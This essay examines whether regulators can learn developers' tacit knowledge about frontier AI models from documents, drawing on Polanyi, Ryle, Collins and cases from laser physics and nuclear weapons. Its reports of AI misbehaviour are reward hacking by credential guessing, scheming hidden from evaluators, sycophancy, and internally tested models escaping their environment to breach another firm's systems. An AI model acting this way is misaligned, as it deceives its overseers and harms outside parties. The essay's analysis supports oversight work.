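# Tacit and experiential knowledge of frontier AI models, and whether written disclosure can pass it to regulators

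## What developers learn about their models, and the argument for sending people to learn it

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI systems of its day. A handful of companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, train such models, use them in their own work and sell access to them. Governments that want to know how dangerous a model is rely mostly on what its developer has written about it. The people who train, test and use the model inside the company know more, including things the company keeps secret and things nobody has written down. They may also have tacit knowledge, meaning knowledge that a person or group uses but has not put into words, or cannot.

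Regulators could demand fuller documents, run the models themselves, or send people to work alongside the developer's staff. Sending people in was a fringe idea until recently, but in 2026 the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let independent assessors work inside their companies. Whether regulators should send people too depends on what those people could learn there, which in turn depends on how a model is made.

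### How a company makes and uses a model

Training begins with pretraining. The developer collects a huge body of text, and the model, a network of adjustable numbers called weights, repeatedly predicts the next token (a word or part of one). After each batch of predictions, a program adjusts the weights to reduce the error, called the loss. Staff watch a plot of the loss throughout the run. The loss usually falls, but sometimes it jumps or levels off, and someone has to decide whether to return to an earlier saved version of the model, change the data or abandon the run.

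Very little of this reaches the public. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, is more than 200 pages long, but its section on training data and process takes up less than a page. That section states that the text came from the public web, public and private datasets, and other models, and that the company filtered it, and it covers the training that followed in one sentence.

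That later training, called post-training, turns a text predictor into an assistant. OpenAI describes its process in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The company first fine-tunes the model on examples of ideal responses written by people or other models. It then applies reinforcement learning, in which the model produces responses to a prompt, a set of reward signals scores them, and the training program makes high-scoring responses more likely. The signals cover qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer, and their relative weights shape how the finished model behaves. Developers may repeat these stages. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, recounts that the Chinese company DeepSeek fine-tuned its R1 model, applied reinforcement learning, fine-tuned again on the best outputs of that stage, and then applied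 reinforcement learning again.

Much reinforcement learning now takes place in "environments", which are simulated workplaces where the model attempts a task and a program or another model grades the result. These environments are easy to get wrong. While training Mythos 5.1, Anthropic staff found that some environments for practising computer use had inadvertently rewarded the model for guessing credentials, and that related cheating had spread to environments outside the training set. They audited every computer-use environment and removed the bad ones from future runs. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* also describes how the company paused its higher-risk environments on pre-release models for several weeks, which people using Claude at the time would not have noticed.

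Developers save copies of a model throughout training, called checkpoints or snapshots, and comparing them can reveal things that the final copy does not. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open models, gives a harmless example. The developers tracked their largest model on a test in which it operates a live computer terminal for dozens of turns. Earlier checkpoints sometimes got stuck sending the same interrupt command repeatedly, and a late round of fine-tuning reduced these loops to below 1%. The released model's benchmark scores show how well it performs, but not that earlier checkpoints had this problem.

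Training fixed the fault in this case, but it can also hide a fault without fixing it. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) draws on work by the testing organisation Apollo Research to describe how this could happen with scheming, in which a model appears to follow instructions while covertly pursuing some other goal. Signs of scheming can increase during training and then vanish because the model has stopped spelling out its reasoning or has learned to phrase it innocently. An examiner who has only the final checkpoint could not tell whether training had removed the scheming or hidden it. The paper also cites a measurement of how often OpenAI's o3 model remarked that it was being evaluated, which rose from 2% to over 20% during one stretch of reinforcement learning.

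Staff evaluate a model before release by running benchmarks, having experts try to get dangerous help from it, and reading transcripts. Anthropic tests several snapshots during development, but the results in its system card come from the final one unless otherwise noted. For the card's section on alignment (roughly, whether the model behaves as its makers intend when nobody is forcing it to), the company's reviewers read hundreds of transcripts by hand and used software to screen far more. At OpenAI, experienced staff also spend time just talking to each new model, in sessions they call "vibe checks".

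By this point the company may already be using the model internally to write code, run experiments and generate training data. Some models are never released. *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (Axios, August 2026) reported that Anthropic staff were making heavy use of a model the company had no plans to release, and that the company routinely trains exploratory versions it never intends to sell. Anthropic described Model 2 as a "noticeable improvement" on many internal tasks. It also acknowledged that it was less confident in its assessment than before, because its most concrete tests no longer captured gains in capability. When tests can't distinguish two models, the assessment has to rely more on the judgment of people who have worked with both, all of whom are employees.

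A developer publishes a system card with a model to describe its tests and safeguards. A risk report is a developer's periodic argument about how dangerous its models are, taken together. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August has sections on the coverage of unreleased models and on the review that a model undergoes before staff may use it. Under its voluntary safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic publishes these reports with some redactions, which may include training methods.

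### A checkpoint that "feels off"

In a hypothetical case, an engineer spends a week fixing bugs with the help of a new checkpoint and tells a colleague that it feels off. When pressed to explain, she can say only that it seems to prioritize finishing over getting things right. The checkpoint passes its tests and the company releases it, with a report that includes the test results but not her impression.

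Everything in that report is true. The company could have added that one engineer had a bad feeling, but a regulator would hardly know what to do with that. The regulator wouldn't know how many earlier checkpoints she has worked with, how often she has such feelings, or how often they turn out to be right. Her colleagues know roughly how seriously to take her because they have sat next to her for two years.

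Something similar happened at OpenAI in April 2025. Before the company updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, some expert testers reported that the new version's behaviour "felt" slightly off. Automated tests and a trial with a small number of users had good results, and OpenAI released the update. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions, and the company began withdrawing it within days. It later concluded that the testers had noticed a problem its measurements missed.

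The episode is good evidence that testers' impressions can pick up something the tests miss, but weaker evidence that what they pick up is hard to write down. The testers had worried about tone and style, and nobody had flagged sycophancy by name in the hands-on testing. Once OpenAI knew what the testers' unease was about, it could try to measure it, and part of its remedy was to build tests for sycophancy into its release process. The episode may also not be typical, since the public heard about these testers because they turned out to be right.

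### The argument in five premises

The case for sending people in, or for letting them run the models, comes down to five premises:

1. Developers know safety-relevant things about their models that are in no document.
2. Some of this knowledge is of a kind that a document cannot convey.
3. Regulators need that part to judge risk well.
4. Hands-on access (permission to run, question or modify a model oneself) or working on site conveys it.
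5. The gain outweighs the costs in regulatory capture, leaks and money.

The conclusion is that regulators need people inside the developer or working directly with the model. Regulatory capture here means that a regulator comes to serve the firms it oversees, or just to share their outlook.

Premise 1 is empirical, and nobody disputes a weak version of it, that developers know things about their models that outsiders don't. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists training data, safety problems that arose during development and internal test results as examples. But much of this is recorded in private documents. The stronger claim, that important knowledge is in no document, is hard to check from outside, because every real case described above is public only because somebody eventually wrote it up.

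Whether access conveys the missing knowledge (premise 4) is also an empirical question. In principle, an experiment could settle it by giving one team of assessors the documents and another team the documents plus access, then comparing how well each predicts a model's later behaviour. Premise 5 combines facts about costs with a judgment about the value of safety.

The conceptual problems are in premises 2 and 3. Premise 2 covers very little knowledge if "cannot convey" means that no possible text would do, but quite a lot if it means no text that a busy company would actually write and a regulator could actually use. The need in premise 3 depends on what judging risk well involves. A regulator needs less of this knowledge to notice a gap in a developer's safety argument than to forecast what the next model will do.

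Even if every premise looks plausible, the argument also fails unless the knowledge regulators need is the same knowledge that documents cannot convey and access provides. A list of reward environments that went wrong matters to risk, but a company could write it down in an afternoon. Perhaps no regulator needs to know about the engineer's bad feeling, even though it is hard to put in writing. An important fact that can be written down and a feeling that can't be do not together justify putting anyone on site.

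Charnock and colleagues come closest to making the full case, but for independent evaluators rather than government officials. They write that staff who build and operate safety systems may hold tacit and procedural knowledge that has no formal record, and that interviews, demonstrations and meetings can draw it out. They present the existence of this knowledge as a reasonable expectation more than a finding. Their examples of tacit knowledge are how engineers approach security problems, improve the performance of agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) and understand the weaknesses of existing systems. These examples come from a passage about the risk that an evaluator might carry such knowledge to a competitor. So premise 4 and the risk of leaking tacit knowledge, one of the drawbacks in premise 5, both depend on visitors acquiring that knowledge during a few months on site.

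### Rival views

One alternative is better documents. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) sets out what a developer should report about the capabilities, usage, safety mitigations and governance of the models it uses internally. Developers could put this information in system cards or in the confidential reports that new laws require. On this view, outsiders are ignorant mainly because nobody has asked precise enough questions, which challenges premise 2. Jacob Charnock is the first author of both this paper and the one on embedded assessments, written five months apart, so one person can evidently support both remedies. Anthropic makes a similar proposal in its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, recommending that third parties decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe and which of those arguments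 are adequate.

The research organisation GovAI objects in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that such reports are valuable but still rest largely on self-reporting. This objection is about trust rather than tacit knowledge. An inspector needs access to check a written figure against the company's logs, but doesn't need to learn anything that can't be written down. So the conclusion could be right even if premise 2 is wrong, in which case the person to send would be more like an auditor than an apprentice.

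Others doubt that insiders know much that matters. In *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?*, a May 2026 post from the safety research group Redwood Research, Buck estimates that the private information he would get from working at a frontier company would be about as useful to him as knowing now what he would otherwise know 2.5 months later. The median guess of the company staff he asked was similar. He argues that most secrets about algorithms and architecture have little bearing on safety. He makes an exception for alignment training, where employees know much more than outsiders about the techniques and what tends to go wrong, and some have moderately changed their views of the risk as a result.

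Buck's estimated gap of two and a half months is small, but he says he is unsure of it, and he talks to company researchers all the time. Few civil servants do, so the gap for a regulator is presumably wider. The estimate also covers only information, not the benefit of using the newest models. A commenter under the post argued that passive access to everything a company knows would still teach less than running one's own experiments there. Buck expected the gap to shrink while competition forced quick releases, and to grow again if a leading company was able to hold models back. Anthropic's Model 2 may be an early sign of that growth, though the company described its improvement over its predecessor as smaller than the previous improvement.

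The remaining rival view rejects premise 3. It holds that regulators can judge a model by its outcomes, meaning what it does in tests, what harm it causes in use and how often it fails. They need no feel for how it came to be that way, just as a buyer can reject a bad car without having worked on the assembly line. This view is attractive for products on the market but works less well for models kept inside the company. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) points out that regulators cannot independently find out which internal systems exist, what those systems can do or how staff use them. In July 2026, models under internal testing at OpenAI escaped their test environment and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A regulator who waited for that outcome could have judged it only after Hugging Face's systems had been breached.

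## Kinds of tacit knowledge

Premise 2 is that a document cannot convey some of what developers know. The idea comes from two mid-twentieth-century philosophers who wrote about bicycles, chess and medical diagnosis. People have since stretched the word "tacit" to cover almost anything someone knows but has not said. It can describe a company's secrets, a bug fix nobody logged or an engineer's intuition about a model, but a regulator would need a quite different way to obtain each of them.

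### Knowing more than we can tell

Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist who turned to philosophy, held in *Personal Knowledge* (1958) that skilled people follow rules "which are not known as such to the person following them" (quoted in brettworks' *Resonant Thoughts*, 2020). He regarded any written rules of an art as maxims, useful only to someone who can work them into a practical grasp of the art. He also wrote in the book that apprentices, by watching and imitating a master, pick up even rules that the master does not explicitly know (quoted in the Polanyi Society's *Glossary of Polanyi's Terminology*). Polanyi put the general claim in its best-known form in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966): "we can know more than we can tell".

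Polanyi (1962), in *Tacit Knowing*, explained this by distinguishing focal from subsidiary awareness. A cyclist has focal awareness of the ride as a whole and subsidiary awareness of the many small muscular adjustments that keep the bicycle upright. Polanyi counted knowledge as tacit to the extent that we cannot say which particulars we are relying on. Nobody can rely on a thing and attend wholly to it at once. A batsman who looks at his bat misses the ball, and the word "table" loses its meaning for anyone who repeats it twenty times while attending to its sound.

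Recognition works the same way, on his account. A medical student can learn the symptoms of a disease from a textbook, but has to learn at the bedside to see them in a patient. We recognise a friend's face at a glance, yet any description we could give would usually fit millions of other people. The British police of the time had witnesses build a likeness from a file of 550 facial features, but the result was still only one clue among others. The atomic spy Klaus Fuchs hesitated over photographs of a suspected accomplice, and recognised the man only after seeing a film of him walking. An engineer who finds that a checkpoint "feels off" may similarly be judging the whole without being able to list the features behind that judgment.

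Polanyi also drew on experiments in which psychologists briefly showed people nonsense syllables and gave them an electric shock after certain syllables. The subjects came to anticipate the shock when one of those syllables appeared, but named the wrong syllables when asked which they were. This is a problem for eliciting tacit knowledge through interviews, because people can predict something correctly while being wrong about how they know it. But Polanyi noted that people could readily observe the cues once somebody had identified them. Similarly, OpenAI's testers felt a vague unease about GPT-4o that turned out to be about sycophancy, and the company could then write tests for it.

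Polanyi used "cannot tell" to mean that a teacher can say a good deal about a skill, but the pupil always has to make an intelligent effort to carry out the instructions, and in doing so discovers something the teacher could not tell him. Studies of a skilled worker's motions can narrow this gap but not close it, because the learner still has to find the knack of combining the separate motions.

This claim is weaker than saying that words are useless. Polanyi argued that understanding any statement is a tacit act. If he was right, premise 2 is true of every document, so it doesn't help us decide whether to send people into AI companies. Drug regulators can understand trial reports, presumably because their training gave them the background they need. Sending people in is justified only if there are facts or abilities that a competent reader would not get from a good document.

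### Ryle's regress

In *Knowing How and Knowing That*, the Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle (1945) argued against the view that people act intelligently by first considering a truth about how to act and then applying it. He imagined a clever chess player who tells a stupid one every rule, tactic and trick he can think of. The stupid player memorises them all but still plays badly, because he doesn't see which maxim fits the position or how to follow it.

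Ryle's main argument is a regress, which runs as follows.

1. Suppose that an act is intelligent only if the person first intelligently considers a proposition about how to do it.
2. Considering a proposition is itself something that people do well or badly. One can pick a silly maxim, or miss the one that applies.
3. By the supposition, then, considering the first proposition intelligently requires first considering a second one.
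4. The second requires a third, and so on without end, so nobody could ever begin.
5. People do act intelligently, so the supposition is false.

Ryle remarked that if nobody had any money, nobody could borrow any. He made another regress argument about the step from thought to action. Something has to turn a maxim into behaviour, and this go-between must both understand the maxim and move the person to act. On the view he was attacking, no single faculty does both, so the go-between splits into a part that understands and a part that acts, and these need a further go-between to join them.

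Ryle also borrowed a puzzle from Lewis Carroll. A pupil understands the premises and conclusion of an argument but doesn't see that the conclusion follows. The teacher adds another truth, that if the premises hold, so does the conclusion. The pupil accepts this but still doesn't see that the conclusion follows, and adding more truths of the same sort won't help him. Ryle concluded that knowing a rule of inference means being able to make the inference.

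Ryle nevertheless thought it was always possible in principle to state why a skilled person succeeds, and he acknowledged that cookery books exist. But cookery writers took their recipes from the practice of people who could already cook, and wrote them for learners. Ryle added that giving advice takes its own abilities, so the best engineer on a training run may not be the right person to write it up.

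For regulators, the most useful part of the paper may be Ryle's distinction between the "museum-possession" and the "workshop-possession" of knowledge. Someone may be able to recite the distance from Oxford to Henley but not use it to work out any other distance. Similarly, an official could know every score in a system card and not notice that two of them are hard to reconcile. That official already has the information in the card and needs better training or a better-trained colleague, so the example does not yet show a need to go to the company.

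### Whether know-how consists of facts

Stanley and Williamson (2001), in *Knowing How*, argued that knowing how to do something is a species of knowing that something is the case. Part of their argument, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* presents it, is grammatical. Someone who knows where to find an Italian newspaper knows a fact that answers a question. "Mary knows how to swim" has the same form, so it should mean that Mary knows, of some way of swimming, that she could swim that way.

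Defenders of this view also have an answer to the regress. The philosopher Carl Ginet pointed out that a person leaving a room turns the doorknob automatically, without considering any proposition, and thereby shows that he knows the knob opens the door. If people can use a fact without first performing an intelligent act of considering it, the regress never starts. Stanley argued that if Ryle's followers insist that every use of a fact is an act that needs know-how, then every use of know-how is presumably such an act too, and their own account faces the same regress. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Gilbert Ryle* objects that modern critics beg the question against Ryle by crediting people with inner states of grasping propositions.

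A swimming lesson illustrates a harder problem for Stanley and Williamson. An instructor points to a swimmer and truthfully tells a beginner, "That is a way in which you could swim too." The beginner believes her, and so knows that this is a way for him to swim, but he still doesn't know how to swim. The usual reply is that he knows the fact under the wrong "mode of presentation", meaning that he thinks of the method as something he has watched rather than in a practical way. Similarly, a man can see in a mirror that somebody's coat is on fire without realising that it is his own, and what he does next depends on whether he thinks of it as his.

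Critics find this too convenient. *Practical modes of presentation* (Glick, 2015) argued that such modes cannot solve the problem, and *Against intellectualism* (Noë, 2005) held that Stanley and Williamson had given no reason to take their proposal seriously. Others suspect that these modes presuppose know-how under another name. Carlotta Pavese's version is the easiest to understand. She compares a practical way of thinking to a computer program, which breaks a task down into operations that the particular system can already execute. By analogy, a training engineer can carry out the instruction "go back to before the spike and skip that data", while a lawyer at a regulator may understand every word and not know where to start.

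Even if Stanley and Williamson are right that know-how consists of facts, a company may not be able to pass it on by writing those facts down. Their defenders have had to explain why Mark, who knows how John could swim, cannot make John a swimmer by telling him. One explanation is that not all factual knowledge passes from one person to another by testimony. An eyewitness to a murder, for example, knows what happened in a way that somebody who heard it from the prosecutor does not. Stanley's own example is a punch-drunk boxer who can say only "This is the way I fight against a southpaw" while he demonstrates it. The boxer has stated a fact, but the sentence would be useless on paper because the reader would not see the demonstration.

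So a fact that someone knows only in a practical way may fail to pass through a text, and premise 2 does not depend on how this debate is resolved. The psychology does not favour a clean split between practical and factual knowledge either. The amnesiac patient HM could form no new memories of facts or events, yet over ten trials he got better at tracing a star that he could see only in a mirror. But someone had to explain the task to him again at the start of each trial. Skilled work probably also usually requires some knowledge that comes in words and some that does not.

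Stanley and Williamson (2017), in *Skill*, observed that a wine-taster knows through his skill that the wine in front of him is a Bordeaux. Tasting takes years to learn, but the taster can pass on this fact in a short sentence to anyone who trusts him. Much of what a regulator wants from an experienced engineer is similar, such as whether a run went wrong. She can write her verdict on a form even if she can't explain there how she reached it. The form wouldn't give the regulator a reason to believe her, but a record of her past verdicts could provide some of that.

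### Collins's three kinds

The sociologist Harry Collins spent decades studying how scientists pass on the ability to build lasers and make delicate measurements. In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), he complained that everybody switches between the dictionary meaning of "tacit", which is what people have not said, and Polanyi's, which is what they cannot say. Collins proposed sorting tacit knowledge by what stops people from making it explicit, and found three obstacles.

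Collins calls the weakest kind relational, because the obstacle to sharing it is how people relate to one another. His book divides it further. Holders keep some of it secret. Some, like a shade of green, is easier to point to than to describe. Some would take too much work to write down, like a storekeeper's knowledge of where ten thousand parts are. Some goes unsaid because of what Collins calls "mismatched saliences", meaning that the holder doesn't realise what the other person needs to hear. Holders also have some knowledge that they don't recognise as knowledge, because they do something that works without noticing that they do it. Collins described all of this as tacit "for no deep reason" in *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, a reply to reviewers of the book.

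Somatic tacit knowledge depends on the human body and brain. The standard example is balancing on a bicycle. A physicist can write out the mechanics of balance, and an engineer might build a machine that uses them, but a rider cannot use the written formula to balance because they would fall off before working through it.

Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a community. Collins gives the example of the rule "do not walk too close to others in the street". Following it requires knowing what counts as too close, which varies with the street and the occasion, and no list of further rules would cover every case. People learn it by living among others who already know. Collins also gives the example of a bakery, where a machine can take over much of the master baker's work but not the judgment of how far a loaf may depart from the ideal and still be acceptable. He thinks that people can in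 principle make relational and somatic knowledge explicit, but that collective knowledge will remain tacit "as far as we can foresee".

Collins expected that machines would not be able to perform actions that depend on social context until someone solved what he called the socialization problem. That forecast now looks less secure, because language models have since become fluent, and often tactful, by training on text that mostly was not written to explain the rules of conversation. The models may have been socialized, in a sense, by reading, or the knowledge may have been easier to write down than Collins supposed. Either way, a large, disorganized body of writing can evidently convey knowledge that a short, careful document leaves out.

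Other critics doubt that the third kind exists. Taber (2013), in *Personal or Collective Knowledge*, reports that Collins places this knowledge in society itself, where brains are connected somewhat like the neurons in one brain, and individuals live on it as parasites. Turner (2013), in *Taking the Collective Out of Tacit Knowledge*, objects that Collins's evidence concerns only social interaction, and that people can learn from one another without the group knowing anything its members don't. The disagreement makes little practical difference to a regulator, because on both views a newcomer learns by taking part.

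Collins also observes that the three kinds of tacit knowledge usually occur together and feel alike to the person who lacks them. Until someone spells it out, even relational knowledge has to be learned through contact with a person who has it. Much of what the laser builders he studied learned from one another was relational. An inspector who spends three months at an AI company may therefore sincerely believe that they had to be there to learn what they did, even if the company could have put all of it in a memo.

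### The economists' objection

The economists Cowan, David and Foray (2000) took that suspicion much further in *The Explicit Economics of Knowledge Codification and Tacitness*. They argue that most of what people call tacit knowledge is simply uncodified, because writing it down costs more than it brings in. They also describe groups whose members once learned from a common manual and have absorbed it so thoroughly that nobody opens it any more. A visitor who sees them working without the manual calls their knowledge tacit, although it has been written down.

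If companies leave some knowledge unwritten because recording it is not worth the cost, the law can give them a reason to record it by requiring disclosure. Suppose a company writes something down when the benefit to itself, b, exceeds the cost, c. A duty to disclose adds an expected penalty for omission, pF, where F is the fine and p is the probability that someone discovers the omission. The company now writes when b + pF > c. For some facts, such as what data a model was trained on, p is high because every regulator knows that every model has training data. For a fact whose existence no outsider suspects, p is close to zero, so raising the fine has very little effect.

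Collins's reply to the management writers Nonaka and Takeuchi also applies here. They described how developers of a home bread-making machine drew out the unspoken technique of kneading and built it into the mechanism. Collins objected that they treated tacit knowledge as whatever people could explain with a bit more effort, which covers only the relational kind. One can add from Polanyi that a codebook is useful only to people who know how to read it, so the work of codifying something includes training its readers.

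People also have to find out what they know before they can write it down. OpenAI could not have paid its testers to write a memo on sycophancy before the GPT-4o update, because none of them had identified sycophancy as the problem. After the update went wrong, writing the tests was clearly worth the money. The economists can keep their theory by counting this discovery step as one more cost, but that is of little use to a regulator, which cannot order a company to write up something that nobody there has yet identified.

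### Five things a developer's staff might know

A hypothetical company has just finished training a model, and a law requires it to disclose what it knows about the model's safety.

The first thing the company's staff know is the data mix, the proportions of web pages, code, books and machine-written text used in pretraining. The company keeps these figures secret, so for outsiders they are concealed relational knowledge. Inside the company they are written in a configuration file, so it is debatable whether such a secret is tacit at all. *At the margins of tacit knowledge* (Lynch, 2013) uses Collins's treatment of secrets to show ambiguities of this kind. The legal duty covers the data mix completely. The company may argue that the figures are confidential, but it can't claim that they are impossible to write down.

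An engineer also made a fix that she never logged. When the loss jumped during a training run, she restarted from a checkpoint saved six hours earlier and skipped a stretch of data. She may not have wanted to spend half an hour writing it up, or may not have thought anyone would care. Either reason makes this relational knowledge. A duty to hand over existing records would not reveal the fix, because no record of it exists. A duty to keep a log would capture the next such fix, and somebody could ask her about this one while she still remembers it.

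The testers also have a habit that nobody has noticed. When they run the model as an agent and it stalls in the first minute, they restart it and count only the runs that got going. Their report therefore gives a failure rate for only some of the runs, though nobody intended to mislead. This is unrecognised relational knowledge. A duty to disclose cannot directly elicit it, because the testers would sign a statement that they had described their method in full, and believe it. An outsider watching them work might spot the habit in an afternoon, and a second team might discover it by trying to reproduce the results from the written method and getting different numbers. Anyone who has noticed the habit can record it in one sentence.

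A senior member of staff looks at a plot of a training run's loss and predicts that the run will fail, some hours before it does, but she can't say what she saw. Polanyi would class this skill with a doctor's ability to recognize a disease. In Collins's scheme it is mostly somatic, with an element that she can teach by pointing at examples. The law can require the company to disclose the curves, her predictions and the outcome of each run. A regulator could use these records to work out how often she is right, and with enough of them it might train a program to do part of her job. But no filing would enable an official to recognize a failing run from its curve as she does.

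Finally, the whole team shares a standard of "good enough" for deciding when a checkpoint is fit for colleagues to use. This is collective knowledge, similar to the baker's judgment of a loaf. The company can publish a threshold, such as failure in fewer than 1% of runs, but someone still has to decide what counts as a failure and which failures to worry about. Commercial pressure can also lower the standard while the published threshold stays the same. A duty to disclose could cover the threshold and a file of past decisions, from which an outsider might learn as law students learn from cases. The outsider would learn more if the company also handed over the messages in which staff argued about those decisions. Given Turner's doubt, the regulator could also have team members judge the same ten checkpoints separately. Disagreement would show that the team had little shared standard to disclose.

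### Two readings of premise 2

The knowledge that most clearly belongs in a safety report usually could be written down but hasn't been. The knowledge that is hard to write down is mostly skill in making judgments. Lawmakers can require companies to record the data mix and fixes that would otherwise go unlogged, and to answer specific questions that auditors then check. Finding an unnoticed habit requires someone to watch the work or repeat it, but only briefly and without an apprenticeship. The strong reading of premise 2 holds only for the eye for curves and the standard of "good enough". For these, a regulator has to either rely on the company's experts, guided by their track records, or give its own staff enough practice to judge for themselves.

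Confusing the two cases wastes effort either way. An agency could send someone to spend a year learning facts that a questionnaire would have produced. If it instead demands more and more detailed written accounts of how to read a loss curve, it will receive pages of accurate maxims that are of little use to anyone who has never watched a training run.

Sending an inspector also leaves the agency with a problem, because she normally reports to her superiors in writing. The company could have written down anything her report conveys, once someone knew to ask for it. What she can't put in writing improves the agency's decisions only if she makes them or is at least present when they are made, and the agency loses it when she takes another job.

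## When written instructions were not enough in other sciences

If tacit knowledge matters in practice, competent people should sometimes fail to repeat technical work from a good written account. This does happen, and in a handful of cases someone has recorded what the people involved were missing and how they eventually got it.

### A laser and a crystal

In early 1970 a Canadian defence laboratory announced the TEA laser, a gas laser that ran at atmospheric pressure. Nobody else had run one at more than about half that pressure. The laser was small and cheap, and anyone who had built the simpler version could build another in a few days.

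In *The TEA Set*, Collins (1974) traced how the technique reached Britain. In the summer of 1971 he found seven British laboratories that had built the laser or were trying to, and he later interviewed scientists at the five North American laboratories that had helped pass it on. Several of the people he spoke to had tried to build the laser from written sources alone, including preprints and internal reports, but none had succeeded. The laboratories that succeeded had visited, phoned or exchanged staff with one that already had a working laser. Four of the twelve transfers he mapped involved somebody moving between laboratories for a long period. He also heard of two failed attempts to learn from a person who "had all the particulars" but had never built the laser.

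Some of this was plain secrecy. Scientists published early articles to show that they were first, and left out details a rival would need. They were more open with visitors, but some answered only what they were asked. One told Collins, "I've always told the truth, nothing but the truth, but not the whole truth."

The hosts also often didn't know which details mattered. In Physics Today's *Q&A*, Collins gave the example of a heavy capacitor that has to sit close to the laser's top electrode. Someone who had seen a working laser would build a frame to hold it there, but someone with only the circuit diagram would naturally put it on the bench. The diagram was correct, but the longer lead would stop the laser from working. Written instructions could also be too demanding. One source laboratory supplied equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that the electrodes had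 to be machined very precisely. One of the laboratories that tried couldn't do it. Another British laboratory got its laser to work with electrodes filed roughly to shape, and an American one succeeded with lengths of aluminium banister rail.

The study is limited as evidence about documents because it had no comparison group working from a full and honest manual, since the early articles were neither full nor honest. Collins also thought the field probably suited his argument unusually well, because it was new and its practitioners had not learned the skills in their training. A later article gave detailed instructions, down to the manufacturers' part numbers, and an American university set out to build a laser from it. The university began by phoning the authors to ask whether the tolerances were really correct. The outcome was still unknown when Collins published.

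*Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins 2001) describes a later case with a clearer before and after. For about twenty years a team at Moscow State University reported that sapphire had a quality factor, or Q, of up to 400 million at room temperature. Q measures how slowly a material's vibrations die away. Physicists wanted high-Q mirrors for gravitational-wave detectors, so groups at Caltech, Stanford, Perth and Glasgow tried to repeat the measurement. Until the summer of 1999 nobody outside Moscow got above about 50 million, and some Western physicists doubted the Russian figures.

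In 1998 members of the Glasgow group spent a week in Moscow, and soon afterwards one of the Russians spent a week in Glasgow, but neither visit produced a high Q. The Glasgow physicists then worked for three weeks on a crystal the Russian had left them, tried 20 ways of suspending it, and reached a Q of only about 20 million. When they told him, he checked his notebooks and found that the crystal was not as good as he had said, but they continued to trust him. He came back the next summer with another crystal, and after a week of long days they measured a Q of over 100 million. A member of the Glasgow team later repeated the measurement at Stanford with no Russian present.

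The experimenter hangs the crystal in a loop of thread inside a vacuum chamber, sets it ringing and times the decay. Any friction in the thread or its clamp drains energy and makes the Q look lower than it is. By watching their visitor, the Glasgow physicists learned to use a much shorter thread and to settle for a poorer vacuum until the final runs, which halved the time they spent pumping out air. They replaced steel piano wire with fine silk, which they greased with lard or by running it behind somebody's ear. Some people's skin worked better than others', and the physicists recorded a "Fred-greased" thread in the laboratory notebook. Above all, they learned to be patient, because they used to accept a figure after getting it several times in a morning, while he kept making tiny adjustments for days before he believed it.

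Almost all of that can be written down, and the Russians had already published some of it. Their book recommended pork fat and included a diagram with a very short thread, which a reader could easily have taken as schematic. The Glasgow group learned from the visits which of many small details were worth the trouble. Judging the right amount of grease was closer to a real skill, and one of the experimenters could say only that he had a feel for it.

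In July 1999, an Australian group briefly reported that it had replicated the result independently, using tungsten wire, so visits weren't the only way to get it. Collins also proposed a remedy that involves no travel, which is for scientists to report how hard a measurement was, including how many months and failed runs the first success took and how many runs a new sample takes now. A reader who knows that success took 165 runs is less likely to give up after 20.

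### Bombs

MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* (1996) reprints a 1995 study he wrote with Graham Spinardi. They asked whether the world could lose the ability to make nuclear weapons if nobody designed any for a couple of generations. To learn how designers work, they interviewed nearly fifty current and former members of the weapons laboratories, mostly at Los Alamos and Livermore in the United States.

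The designers said that their computer models left out important physics and that they relied on judgment to know when to trust the models. They said a new designer took about five years to become useful. One had tried to put everything he knew into a classified textbook and found the subject "too dynamic". This testimony is partly self-interested, since many designers opposed a ban on nuclear tests, and saying that nobody could write down their craft gave them a good argument against it. But MacKenzie and Spinardi point out that the minority in the laboratories who favoured a ban did not deny the role of tacit knowledge.

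The Soviet and British nuclear weapons programmes provide evidence that does not depend on designers' opinions. Both first tried to copy the bomb the United States dropped on Nagasaki. The Soviet team had a detailed diagram and description from the spy Klaus Fuchs, but still took four years, slightly longer than the original project. Its leader, Yuli Khariton, recalled that Soviet scientists had to do all the same calculations and experiments anyway. The British had more than twenty people who had worked at Los Alamos and who compiled a manual from memory, but the programme took five years and changed the design. In 1944 British planners expected to need fewer than 400 staff for all atomic research. By 1952 there were more than 5,000, including over 1,000 working on weapons.

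It is hard to say how much of this delay came from missing skill, because each country also had to produce its own plutonium, and Britain had fewer resources than the United States. The British had taken part in the original work but were no faster than the Soviets, who had only papers, so the comparison doesn't obviously favour personal contact. The first tests of the later nuclear powers also all seem to have succeeded, which MacKenzie and Spinardi accept is on its face evidence against their view.

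The United States later had trouble remaking a classified material code-named Fogbank, which it had used in the W76, a warhead for submarine-launched missiles. The government stopped making Fogbank around the end of the 1980s and needed it again when it began to refurbish the warheads. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in 2009 that the responsible agency had kept few records of how to make the material and that almost all the staff who knew had retired or left. These problems added $69 million to the cost of the refurbishment programme and delayed it by at least a year.

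Better records would have helped but might not have been enough. According to an account published the same year in Los Alamos's *Nuclear Weapons Journal*, workers re-created the historical process and still got a faulty product. Investigators eventually found that the process depended on an impurity in the original raw material, and that modern cleaning removed it. The original workers had not known that the impurity mattered, so they could not have passed that on, except by accident, even if they had written down everything they knew or stayed to train their successors.

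### Two repairs in biology

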